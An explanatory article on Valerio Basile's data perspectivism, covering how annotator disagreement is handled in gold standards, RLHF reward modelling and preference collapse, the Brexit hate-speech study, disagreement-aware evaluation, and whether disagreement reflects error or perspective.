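# Valerio Basile's data perspectivism and whose values language models learn

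## How human labels and preferences train a model

Many AI systems learn from human judgments, such as labels that mark a comment as hateful or acceptable, or choices between two chatbot answers. People often disagree on these, which raises the question of whose judgment the model learns. Valerio Basile, a computer scientist and associate professor at the University of Turin, studies this disagreement, mainly in systems that classify text, such as hate speech detectors. He and his collaborators hold that a dataset should keep every person's label, a position they call data perspectivism. Other researchers have raised related concerns about language models that train on human preferences.

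### Annotation and the gold standard

An annotator is a person who labels or compares examples for training or testing a model. *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (Basile, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a set of items, write guidelines for the thing they want to detect, fix the permitted labels and recruit annotators, who may be experts, crowdworkers from an online platform or, quite often, the researchers' own students and friends. Several people label the same item, and the researchers then aggregate those labels into one. The result is a gold standard, a dataset with one label per item, which developers treat as correct in both training and testing. If seven of ten annotators call a comment hateful, its gold-standard label is "hateful", and a classifier that outputs "acceptable" is counted as wrong, even though three annotators chose that label.

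When researchers keep each annotator's label separate, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, call the labels disaggregated. Most researchers instead reduce them to one label per case. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes majority voting as the most common, fastest and cheapest way to remove disagreement. Some projects have annotators discuss a case until they agree, which also leaves one label. The answers chosen by majority vote need not match any one person's. In a radiology study that Cabitza and colleagues cite, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of cases.

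Before aggregating labels, researchers usually measure how far the annotators agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which everyone gave the same label. It overstates agreement on easy tasks, because people who guess will sometimes choose the same label. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, corrects for this: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two people who each call half the comments hateful would agree on 50 percent by chance, so if they actually agree on 75 percent, kappa is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also works when annotators label only some of the items. Scores can be low even on questions that aren't matters of taste. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of the perspectivist paper, cite a kappa of 0.25 for the grading of ovarian cancer slides.

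Researchers commonly read a low agreement score as a sign that the task is hard or the guidelines are poor. This reading assumes what Basile calls an unwritten postulate, that each item has exactly one correct label and human judgments converge on it. Majority voting makes sense if the postulate holds. If each annotator is right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 78 percent of the time, and adding more votes improves accuracy further. If the postulate is false, the vote measures which opinion is more common among the people who took part.

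In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that annotation practice still largely treats disagreement as noise. They also see reason to distrust high agreement, because crowdworkers report that clients reject work and withhold pay when answers depart from what the instructions seem to require. Some of the consensus may therefore come from people guessing the expected answer.

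Aroyo and Welty's influential *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) challenged seven "myths" of annotation, beginning with the myth of one truth. Their evidence came mostly from medical text. Annotators read a sentence with two highlighted terms and chose the relation it expressed between them. One sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, and everyone chose "treats". Another said that, with antibiotics in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The annotators split between "treats" and "prevents". The terms were the same in both sentences, but the second is vague about how they relate. The split in the labels reflects that vagueness, and keeping only the majority label discards this information.

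Aroyo and Welty found that the usual remedies for disagreement among annotators did not work well. More detailed guidelines increased agreement without improving the labels, because annotators had to make choices they did not believe in. Medical experts agreed with each other on only 30 percent of the sentences, and tended to mark a relation they knew to be true even where the sentence did not express it. Aroyo and Welty proposed collecting labels from a crowd, recording how many people chose each relation, and giving ambiguous sentences less weight in training. In their tests, the spread of answers stabilized at around 15 people per sentence.

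Their method discards annotators who persistently disagree with the crowd and have no like-minded colleagues, and they report that such measures were more than 90 percent effective at finding low-quality workers. A careful person with a rare opinion could fail the same test. This matters little when annotators disagree about what a sentence about typhus means, but it matters more when they disagree about whether a joke is hateful, which the experiments did not test.

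### From preference labels to a language model

The idea that a chatbot's answer has one correct label was doubtful from the start. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), notes that its comparisons have no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two texts are similar. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) set out the standard form of RLHF in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

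Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good example answers. It generates two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. An annotator picks the better one, and that choice is a preference label. With many such labels the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices:

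P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The left side is the probability that an annotator picks A over B. On the right, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and if A scores 2 points higher, the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for who is choosing, so each response gets the same score for every annotator.

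The last step is optimisation. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score highly. Left unchecked, this would also reward text that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity they maximise is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

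where π is the set of probabilities that the model in training gives to possible responses, and π_ref is the same for the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains on the preference labels without a separate reward model but aims at the same optimum.

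Annotators often disagree at the comparison stage. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, annotators who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A second group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a similar rate, 72 percent, and gives some evidence for voting. The most common answer among three annotators matched the researchers' own choice 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single annotator, so voting removed some error, at least if the researchers' taste is the standard. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 65 percent of the hardest pairs, but on about 95 percent of the comparisons they had discussed. The percentages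 are consistent with discussion having exposed mistakes or having produced a shared convention.

### Seven votes to three

Suppose ten annotators compare A and B, and seven prefer A. Majority voting records only that A won, exactly as it would after a vote of ten to nil. A reward model that trained on this record alone would have no reason to stop widening the gap between the scores, since each increase fits the single label a little better. (In practice the other comparisons in the dataset, and the end of training, hold it back.)

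Keeping all ten votes preserves the split in the reward model. The best-fitting probability for A is now 0.7, so σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7, and the gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

The optimisation step may not preserve the split between annotators. In the solution Zeng and colleagues give for the objective above, the ideal model produces a response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β). If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the odds of A against B are e^(0.85/β), which is (7/3)^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds are 7 to 3, and the model's answers match the annotators' vote. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10 and the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so users would almost never see B, even though three in ten annotators preferred it.

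In practice, β is usually small. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical choices between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds from the vote to between the 10th and the 100th power. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse and show that it can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They also trace part of the distortion to the starting model. If that model already favours A by 3 to 1, a 7 to 3 vote for A produces final odds of 7 to 1, even at β = 1. So a developer can keep every vote, fit the reward model faithfully, and still end up with a model that gives nearly everyone the majority's answer.

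The ratio of 4,800 to 1 is the optimum of the training objective, and real training may stop short of it. Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping reduces the effect but doesn't change the optimum. Slocum and colleagues point out that the sharpening isn't always harmful, because when minority votes are mistakes, it removes them much as a majority vote would. In one widely used preference dataset, they say, annotators disagree 37 percent of the time, and much of this disagreement is thought to be random noise. Whether losing the 30 percent is harmful therefore depends on whether the three votes for B were mistakes or real preferences.

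### What anonymous votes leave out

The vote alone cannot show whether individual annotators are torn or firmly disagree with each other. Two large populations could each favor A over B by 70 to 30 for different reasons. In the first, everybody is torn and picks A with probability 0.7 on any given day. In the second, 70 percent of people always pick A and 30 percent always pick B. If we draw annotators at random from either population, ask each of them once, and discard their names, the votes follow the same distribution, and Bradley-Terry training finds the same gap of 0.85 between the scores of A and B. Yet 30 percent of the second population firmly object to A, while nobody in the first does.

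Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no analysis of anonymous either/or votes can separate such cases, however many votes there are. They add a third possibility, that some people had no preference but the interface required them to choose. If 40 percent prefer A and 60 percent have no preference and pick at random, the vote again comes out at 70 to 30, though no one prefers B. An option to abstain would reveal who has no preference.

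Researchers can tell wavering from firm division by asking the same annotator the same question twice. In both of the imagined populations, two different people disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). One person asked twice gives different answers 42 percent of the time in the wavering population and never in the divided one. Saravanan and colleagues show that subtracting the second rate from the first and halving the result gives what they call persistent disagreement, the variance between annotators in their average answer. Their tests use synthetic data, and their proof assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first once their settled leanings are fixed. A real annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it to be consistent would look firmer than they are.

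Anonymous votes also don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that developers cannot use anonymous preferences to learn the average reward across differing users. For example, if seven annotators each have a personal reward for A that is 5 higher than for B, and three have a reward for B that is 5 higher than for A, A gets about 70 percent of the votes and its average reward is 2 higher. If the three dissenters' gap rises to 15, the vote barely changes, because they were already choosing B nearly every time, but the average reward is now 1 higher for B. Pluralistic alignment deals with what a model should do for such a group, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from perspectivist work on the data itself.

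Recording which annotator cast each vote recovers some of the missing information. It helps little with a single pair, because one answer doesn't show whether a person holds a firm opinion or chose on a whim. Across many pairs, a researcher can check whether the same three people keep disagreeing with the other seven, and on what subjects.

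## Basile's case for keeping every annotator's judgment

Basile's argument starts by distinguishing objective tasks from subjective ones. He defines an objective task as one where the label depends only on the item, so careful annotators should agree, apart from a little noise. In a subjective task, the label also depends on who is judging. Marking the nouns in a sentence is close to the objective end of the scale, and people who disagree about it have usually misread the rules or made a mistake. Judging whether language is offensive is near the subjective end, and Basile holds that all the annotators' opinions are correct in such cases. He concludes that a gold standard for a subjective task should give equal weight to differing opinions. He also wants researchers to publish every annotation and test models against the unaggregated labels.

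### Weak and strong perspectivism

In 2023 Cabitza and colleagues turned this into a general programme and extended it to fields usually considered objective, such as medicine. They define weak perspectivism as collecting labels from as many people as possible and then reducing them to one per item before training, usually by a vote. A meeting where several experts give their views and settle on one diagnosis would also qualify. Careful dataset builders already do something close to weak perspectivism, and it appeals even to researchers who believe in a single right answer, because a large majority is less likely to be wrong than one person.

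Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels through training and evaluation. The easiest method is to copy each item once per label, which needs no new software. If seven of ten annotators call a comment hateful, the training set contains seven copies marked "hateful" and three marked "acceptable". Training on a soft label of 70 percent hateful has much the same effect. Both methods preserve the split in the vote but not who voted which way. Other methods keep that information too, by training a model to predict each annotator's labels separately.

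Cabitza and colleagues argue that a majority label can represent very few of the people who produced it. In a study of emotion recognition, annotators agreed with the majority judgment 44% of the time on average, compared with 76% for the 13 radiologists mentioned earlier.

Perspectivists would expect such low agreement with the majority, but ordinary error also produces it, so these figures don't show that the annotators held different legitimate views. If every question has one correct answer, three annotators who are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent mistakes will each match the majority on only 79 percent of items.

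Some of the benefits that Cabitza and colleagues list are moral. A classifier trained on majority labels presents the larger group's opinion to users as if it were objective advice, while keeping separate labels gives a voice to minorities and to people who would be intimidated in a group discussion. Other benefits are practical. Disagreement shows which cases are borderline, and a model trained on it can indicate uncertainty, which may make a doctor less likely to defer to it automatically. A model could also learn which mistakes people typically make. This last benefit is in tension with the moral case, because someone must first decide which minority labels are mistakes, and Cabitza and colleagues question whether that is plausible.

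Basile and his coauthors admit three drawbacks. Recruiting more annotators takes time and money, and may be impractical in medicine or for very large datasets. Most standard machine learning methods are designed for one label per item. Evaluation is also harder without a single answer to compare against.

They recommend letting annotators choose several labels, choose "none of these", or object to the available options. For a choice between two labels, they suggest at least 12 annotators, enough for a statistically significant majority. The annotators should differ in origin, culture and expertise, and say how confident they are in each answer. Researchers should report who the annotators were, what incentive they received and how long the work took. A weak perspectivist could accept much of this advice too. A more distinctive suggestion is to look for coherent minorities, groups of annotators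 who tend to agree with one another, and to take the majority opinion within each group.

### The Brexit study

In *Whose Opinions Matter?*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021) tried this group-by-group approach on tweets about Brexit. They collected tweets from the days around the June 2016 referendum, filtered them for keywords about immigration, Islam and foreigners, and picked 1,120 at random. Six volunteers each labelled every tweet for hate speech, aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotypes, using the same guidelines. Three of them, the Target group, were first- or second-generation immigrants and students from developing countries, all of Muslim background. The other three, the Control group, were researchers of Western background with experience in linguistic annotation.

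For hate speech, Fleiss' kappa was 0.58 within the Target group and 0.43 within the Control group, but only 0.35 for all six people. Akhtar and colleagues also wanted to know which tweets divided the groups, and for this they used a polarization index. It begins with a measure of agreement within any set of n annotators:

a = χ²/n = ((n₁ − n₀)/n)²

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people who chose each of the two labels, and χ² is the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the votes depart from an even split. The result is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the votes divide equally. (The printed equation has an extra "1 −", which contradicts the article's own worked examples.) For two groups the index is

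P = ½ (a_Target + a_Control) × (1 − a_all)

P is high when each group agrees internally but the six annotators together do not. Suppose a tweet gets three votes for "hateful" and three against. If all three "hateful" votes come from the Target group, P is 1. If two come from one group and one from the other, agreement within each group is 1/9 and P is about 0.11. If the votes were anonymous, these two cases would look the same.

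The researchers first used the index in 2019 to delete the most polarizing tweets from the training data, because these seemed to confuse the classifier. In *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) used the index to group annotators by their labels, without knowing their backgrounds. Their method tries every possible division and keeps the one with the highest average index.

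In the Brexit study, the researchers knew the annotators' backgrounds, so they could check the method. For hate speech, the real division between Target and Control had an average index of 0.14, and no other division scored above 0.09. The real division also scored highest for aggressiveness and offensiveness, but another division scored slightly higher for stereotypes. The labels alone were therefore usually enough to identify the two groups, at least among six people recruited for their contrasting backgrounds.

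On 62 tweets, everyone in the Target group said the tweet was hateful and everyone in the other group said it was not. One of these tweets called a refugee a murdering savage and a terrorist. Pooling the votes on any of the 62 gives a tie. All six annotators agreed that a tweet was hateful only 13 times.

Akhtar and colleagues then made a separate gold standard for each group, by majority vote among its three members, and trained a BERT classifier on each. BERT is a language model from Google. A combined classifier, which they call Inclusive, flags a tweet if either group's classifier does. The baseline learned from the labels of all six annotators, aggregated in the usual way. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the positive and negative classes. F1 combines precision (how many of the flagged tweets should be flagged) with recall (how many of the tweets that should be flagged are caught).

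| Category | Aggregated baseline | Control | Target | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.684 | 0.514 | 0.736 | 0.730 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.686 | 0.679 | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Offensiveness | 0.720 | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.793 |
| Stereotype | 0.541 | 0.514 | 0.640 | 0.649 |

The Inclusive classifier beat the baseline in every category. But the Target classifier beat Inclusive in three of the four, and the Control classifier did worse than the baseline in three. Most of the gain seems to come from the Target group's labels, and combining the two perspectives added little. On hate speech, the Control classifier's average recall was 0.518, barely above the 0.5 that a classifier would get by never flagging anything. The Control annotators may have marked too few tweets as hateful for a classifier to learn from.

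The study is also very small. The test set was 15 percent of the tweets, or 168, and would contain about 16 hateful ones if they were as common there as in the whole dataset. A few different predictions could noticeably change the scores. Three people cannot represent Muslim immigrants or Western researchers. The groups differed in both background and annotation experience, so it is unclear which caused the gap. Each group's gold standard still discards the opinion of anyone outvoted two to one.

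The 2020 experiments used more tweets but less information about the annotators. On a set of 6,361 tweets, 100 of them racist, Inclusive raised recall for racism from 0.194 to 0.612 but lowered precision from 0.852 to 0.532. Nearly half of the tweets it flagged were false alarms according to the aggregated labels, though a minority of annotators may have found some of them racist.

Akhtar and colleagues say this kind of test is unfair to a model with several perspectives. They suggest that developers could favour the classifier trained by the targets of hate speech or use Inclusive. Their description of Inclusive as giving every perspective an equal voice isn't quite accurate, because a group that considers a tweet hateful overrides one that doesn't. They acknowledge that this biases the classifier towards finding hate.

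### Testing against more than one answer

Basile had already objected to aggregated test sets in 2020, and illustrated the problem with a simulation. Ten artificial annotators, in two camps of five, chose between two labels for each of 1,000 items. Basile varied the task's difficulty (the chance that an annotator makes a mistake) and its subjectivity (the chance that the correct label for an item depends on the annotator's camp). He set both between 0 and 0.4, ran each combination ten times, and trained a small neural network on the results.

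With majority labels and no subjectivity, the network's accuracy fell as the task became more difficult, as expected. This relationship weakened as the task became more subjective, so accuracy was no longer a good guide to difficulty. When Basile then trained and tested a separate network on each of the ten annotators' labels and averaged the accuracies, the relationship between accuracy and difficulty was much clearer.

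He takes this as evidence that every annotator's opinion matters for fair evaluation. However, the design puts majority voting at a disadvantage, because the camps are equal in size and an item that divides them produces a five-to-five tie unless somebody makes a mistake. The simulation also assumes that background causes some of the disagreement. It shows how aggregation would handle such disagreement, but not how much of it real datasets contain. Basile offers the simulation as an illustration of the argument and doesn't claim that it proves the method works in practice.

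Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, made this case across language tasks in general. They trace disagreement to differences between people, ambiguity in the item, and context, since the same person may answer differently on another day or lose concentration. Other researchers had proposed removing disagreement from test sets, or scoring models only on items where annotators agree. Basile and colleagues reply that this raises scores by hiding what the task is really like. They point out that machine translation researchers have long accepted more than one correct output, and they want similar standards for classifiers.

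One option is to compare a model's probabilities with the shares of annotators who chose each label, using a measure called cross-entropy:

H = −Σ p ln q

For each label, p is the share of annotators who chose it and q is the probability the model gives it. Lower scores are better. Suppose seven of ten annotators call a comment hateful. A model that gives "hateful" a probability of 99 percent scores 1.39, and one that gives it 70 percent scores 0.61. Both predictions would count as correct in an ordinary accuracy test.

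Some of the same researchers organised a competition in 2021 with language and image datasets. In nearly all cases, models that took disagreement into account had the best cross-entropy. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since those models were built to capture the spread of annotators' answers and cross-entropy measures how well they do that. A model would also score well by reproducing a spread that came from careless annotators.

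### How far the argument reaches language models

In their 2023 article, Cabitza and colleagues ask "whose opinion is the model relying on in its prediction?" One could also ask this about a reward model, but they are writing about supervised classifiers, such as systems that detect hate speech or support a diagnosis. They come closest to preference learning in their list of open problems, where they suggest that if annotators ranked the possible labels instead of choosing one, researchers could borrow methods from social choice, the study of how to combine individual rankings into a group decision. A preference label is a ranking of two responses, so the suggestion would extend to RLHF, though they don't make that connection. Social choice would also bring back the problem of aggregation, since most of its methods produce one collective result.

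In November 2024 Basile gave a keynote talk in Bolzano, Italy. The abstract (Basile, 2024, in *Modeling and Evaluation for Perspectivist NLP*) presents the proposal to never aggregate annotations and mentions datasets for "training or few-shotting models". Few-shotting means putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt, so the abstract extends the approach to a newer way of using models. Its own examples are still irony and undesirable language, and it does not mention preference labels or alignment.

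Language models have a larger place in NLPerspectives, a workshop series whose proceedings Basile has co-edited. NLPerspectives' *Call for Papers* (2026) listed perspectivist text generation as one of 15 suggested topics. According to NLPerspectives' *Programme* for the May 2026 meeting, Cabitza's keynote covered both predictive and generative AI. Cabitza argued that both depend on data from many people, yet AI is still expected to simplify this plurality, for instance by giving one "correct" label. The abstract's main example was again medical diagnosis. Other researchers presented work on how well language models cover political perspectives, including views on Serbian politics and society. Basile presented a measure of systematic disagreement and, with three colleagues, a study of hurtful language.

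These texts give reasons to keep annotators' judgments separate, but they don't cover how a chatbot should respond to people who disagree. That question is the subject of pluralistic alignment, and perspectivist datasets could provide the evidence for it, according to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

### The manifesto and Valette's criticism

Basile is also one of the main proponents of the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, which asks researchers to publish datasets with all individual labels and to develop evaluation methods that reflect every perspective. According to the manifesto, aggregation and harmonization, in which annotators discuss an item until they agree, "destroy any personal opinion, nuance, and rich linguistic knowledge". In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) quotes this passage and argues that the manifesto overlooks the annotators' working conditions.

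Valette, a researcher at the Inalco language institute in Paris, compares annotation to a production line. A project manager designs the task, a curator checks the work, and annotators label fragments without seeing the whole. The work is repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and labelling hate speech means reading abuse over and over. Valette notes that the manifesto mentions pay only in a footnote. Perspectivism could increase this work if every item needs 12 annotators. Cabitza and colleagues do want researchers to report incentives and working conditions, but reporting alone doesn't raise annotators' pay.

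Valette would rather have fewer, better-paid people use text-analysis software to interpret carefully assembled collections of whole texts. Where possible, researchers would use information that already comes with a text, such as the rating attached to a review. This would spare annotators some unpleasant work, but such information can't replace annotators in a study like the one on Brexit. A rating records the writer's opinion, whereas Akhtar and colleagues wanted to know how the people targeted by a tweet would read it.

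Valette also objects that perspectivism "mistakes sincerity for truth". An honest label records what the annotator thinks, which may not be a fact about the text. Valette argues that researchers who want to study annotators' sincere reactions should also ask whether those annotators were tired, hungry or worried, since mood could matter as much as culture.

The objection is weaker against Basile's original claim, which covers only subjective tasks, than against its extension to medicine. Muslim immigrants' sincere reactions to a tweet are part of the answer to whether it offends them, but a radiologist can be sincere and still miss a tumour.

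Basile was one of seven editors of the proceedings that published Valette's paper. Another editor, Gavin Abercrombie, returned to the subject at the 2026 workshop with *What is Truth in NLP?* Basile had already conceded part of the criticism in the 2021 paper, which lists state of mind and lapses of attention among the causes of disagreement. A dataset that keeps every label also keeps the labels those lapses produce. Cabitza and colleagues include among the open problems how to separate subjectivity from error and when that is possible at all.

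## Whether disagreement is error or a difference in perspective

The best argument for aggregation is that one person's label is unreliable. People misread comments, get tired, click the wrong button and contradict themselves. A vote cancels many of these errors if they are independent, whereas a model trained on every label will learn the errors along with the opinions.

In some tasks, annotators' opinions are also irrelevant. Suppose a platform bans threats but allows insults. An annotator who marks a vicious insult as banned because they think it should be has labelled it wrongly, even if the opinion is sincere. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues distinguished annotation that enforces a rule from annotation that records people's beliefs. If researchers want to enforce a rule, disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that it is unclear, and a vote or an expert's decision can settle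 the matter. If they want to record beliefs, a vote discards beliefs they set out to collect. Part of the dispute over gold standards is therefore about what a dataset is for.

In practice, beliefs also affect how people apply rules. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which annotators judged either facts or whether those facts amounted to breaking a rule. For example, they said whether an outfit matched a description, or whether it broke a dress code that used the same description. They were less willing to report a breach than the features that made it one, apparently because they considered what would happen to the person being judged.

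Voting can also fail when a question has one right answer, because it reduces random mistakes but preserves any that most of the annotators share. Fleisig and colleagues point out that American workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk are disproportionately young and white, and that a few prolific people can supply much of a dataset. They also object to calling an annotator biased for being far from the average. If that annotator belongs to the community under discussion and knows more about it than the others do, the average may reflect the others' prejudice.

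The causes of disagreement in their review include carelessness, lack of skill, vague tasks and missing context, as well as differences in experience and opinion. Some apparent mistakes have causes that the researchers overlooked. Venezuelan workers appeared to mislabel images because the Spanish translations of some English words cover slightly different sets of objects. In another image task, people disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

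*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025), which Basile co-wrote, assumes that background and beliefs explain only part of the disagreement between annotators, and it excludes tasks with a single correct answer. The two sides therefore agree that datasets contain both errors and opinions, and the practical problem is telling them apart.

### Asking people again

One way to tell error from a difference in perspective is to ask the same annotators the same questions twice. This method is older than Basile's *A Measure of Systematic Disagreement* (2026). *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) applied it to four tasks. Two are usually considered subjective: deciding whether a text is offensive, and whether its sentiment is positive, negative or objective. The other two are usually considered objective: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment),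 and whether a word such as "it" refers to anything (part of anaphora resolution).

Each task used 50 items on which earlier annotators had often disagreed. Of the 30 crowdworkers recruited in the United States, 16 completed both rounds, two weeks apart. The annotators changed their answers about a quarter of the time. The table gives the agreement rates in percent.

| Task | Two different people | Same person, two weeks apart | Gap |
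|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3 | 74.4 | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 63.6 | 69.2 | 5.6 |
| Entailment | 58.6 | 72.6 | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 76.2 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
| All four | 66.7 | 74.2 | 7.5 |

Two people disagreed 33.3 percent of the time, and one person asked twice disagreed with themselves 25.8 percent of the time. By the reasoning of Saravanan and colleagues, the gap between these rates reflects settled differences between people. Inconsistency could therefore account for a little over three quarters of the disagreement, which supports the case for aggregation. But the items were unusually contentious and the sample was small, so the share could be quite different in a whole dataset. Some people may also have changed their minds in the two weeks between answers.

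The gap was largest for entailment, a supposedly objective task, and less than half as large for offensive language. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected the opposite. So a researcher can't safely judge from a task's name whether its minority labels are mistakes.

They also expected an item to be subjective if people disagree with each other but give the same label when asked again, and ambiguous or difficult if people also change their own labels. To check, two researchers read the items and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These judgments had no significant relationship with the agreement rates. The two researchers' agreement with each other was also low, with scores ranging from 0.02 for anaphora to 0.47 for entailment. Repeated labels can measure how stable an opinion is, but this experiment doesn't show that they can explain why people disagree.

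Repeated answers from the same person could still be used to reduce noise. If each person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, they will agree with themselves at a rate of p² + (1 − p)². The 74.4 percent rate for offensive language implies that p is about 0.85. Asking each person three times and taking their most common answer would raise the chance of getting their usual answer to about 0.94, if the answers are independent and the items equally hard. This is also a majority vote, but only among one person's answers, so a larger group can't overrule anyone. It would triple the cost of annotation, though, and few researchers collect even a second answer. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves.

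Another method is to ask annotators for their reasons. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset built to separate errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 entailment items and explained their choices, producing 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each label was valid given its explanation. An annotator who rejects their own earlier label has probably found a mistake. If colleagues accept the reasons for a label they didn't choose, the item probably has more than one defensible answer. This evidence is better than a vote, but it took 7,732 extra judgments, or about 15 per item.

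Annotators sometimes disagree because the guidelines are faulty. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), annotators looked for appeals to different kinds of value in commercial documents. Most of the instability in their annotations came from a few criteria that were hard to apply, and nearly half of the sentences covered fitted more than one category. A researcher could reduce such disagreement by rewriting the criteria, without deciding whose opinion is right.

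Even stable, sincere opinions may be bad training data. Lo and colleagues discuss a warning from earlier research that a hate speech classifier trained on labels from white supremacists would harm the people they target. Those labels would reflect a real perspective and pass every test above, so developers still have to decide which perspectives a system should act on.

### Whether perspectives follow demographic groups

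If disagreement reflects perspective, the labels should show some pattern across people. In the Brexit study, the pattern largely matched the backgrounds of six specially chosen annotators. EPIC, an English irony dataset that Basile helped create, allows a broader test. It contains 14,172 labels from 74 annotators on 3,000 texts from Twitter and Reddit, and records each annotator's gender, generation and nationality.

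In 2023 Lo and Basile grouped the EPIC annotators by how they labelled the texts. The groups matched gender, generation and nationality only weakly, perhaps because perspectives on irony cut across these categories. But clustering produces groups even from random labels, so the weak match could also mean that some of the groups are noise.

*Labels have Human Values* (2026) reports a similar analysis of DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Grouping the raters by gender alone barely reduced disagreement within groups, while grouping them by gender, ethnicity, age, locality and education together reduced it much more. Some of that reduction may be automatic, because people in smaller groups have fewer others to disagree with, and a group of one has no disagreement. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups*,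 warn that the usual agreement measures are poorly suited to comparing groups and are sensitive to differences in group size.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this problem directly. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators in the United States. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B, with the same kind of output layer as a reward model, to predict each annotator's answers. One version received only the text, another also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an identification number for the annotator. They trained each version 30 times per task, with different random seeds.

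When the test used new texts but annotators already seen in training, demographic traits improved predictions a little, and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Using the traits along with the number made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new, the traits gave almost no benefit over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then looked at whose opinions the model had predicted better in the first test when given their traits. The largest gains were for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set, with no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model was apparently using rare profiles to identify individuals and learn their habits. Learning those habits was still useful, because the versions with identification numbers better predicted how opinions would split on contentious texts.

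Some evidence does support using demographic traits. Fleisig and others found in 2023 that these traits predicted individual ratings better than raters' identification numbers did. Race helped predict disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education did not. Raters' social media use and their views on whether toxic content is a problem, which a demographic profile leaves out, were also very informative.

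Lo and colleagues built PersEval, an evaluation framework that separates the annotators who supply the training data from the users whose labels the model must predict. This is closer to how people use a deployed system, because its developers have usually never met its users. In one set of experiments, Lo and colleagues prompted two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, without training either. In the first condition, they gave the model only the text. In the second, they also told it to answer as someone with one of the user's traits, such as "a person from Generation X". If they knew several traits, they asked once for each and took a majority vote. In the third, the prompt included five of the user's own earlier labels and no traits. The scores are F1, for the positive class in the first three datasets and averaged over all classes in DICES.

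| Dataset | Llama: text only | Llama: traits | Llama: past labels | Mixtral: text only | Mixtral: traits | Mixtral: past labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.529 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.487 | 0.507 | 0.553 |
| Brexit | 0.502 | 0.527 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.344 | 0.448 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.593 | 0.515 | 0.626 | 0.648 | 0.644 | 0.632 |
| DICES | 0.290 | 0.298 | 0.355 | 0.232 | 0.256 | 0.306 |

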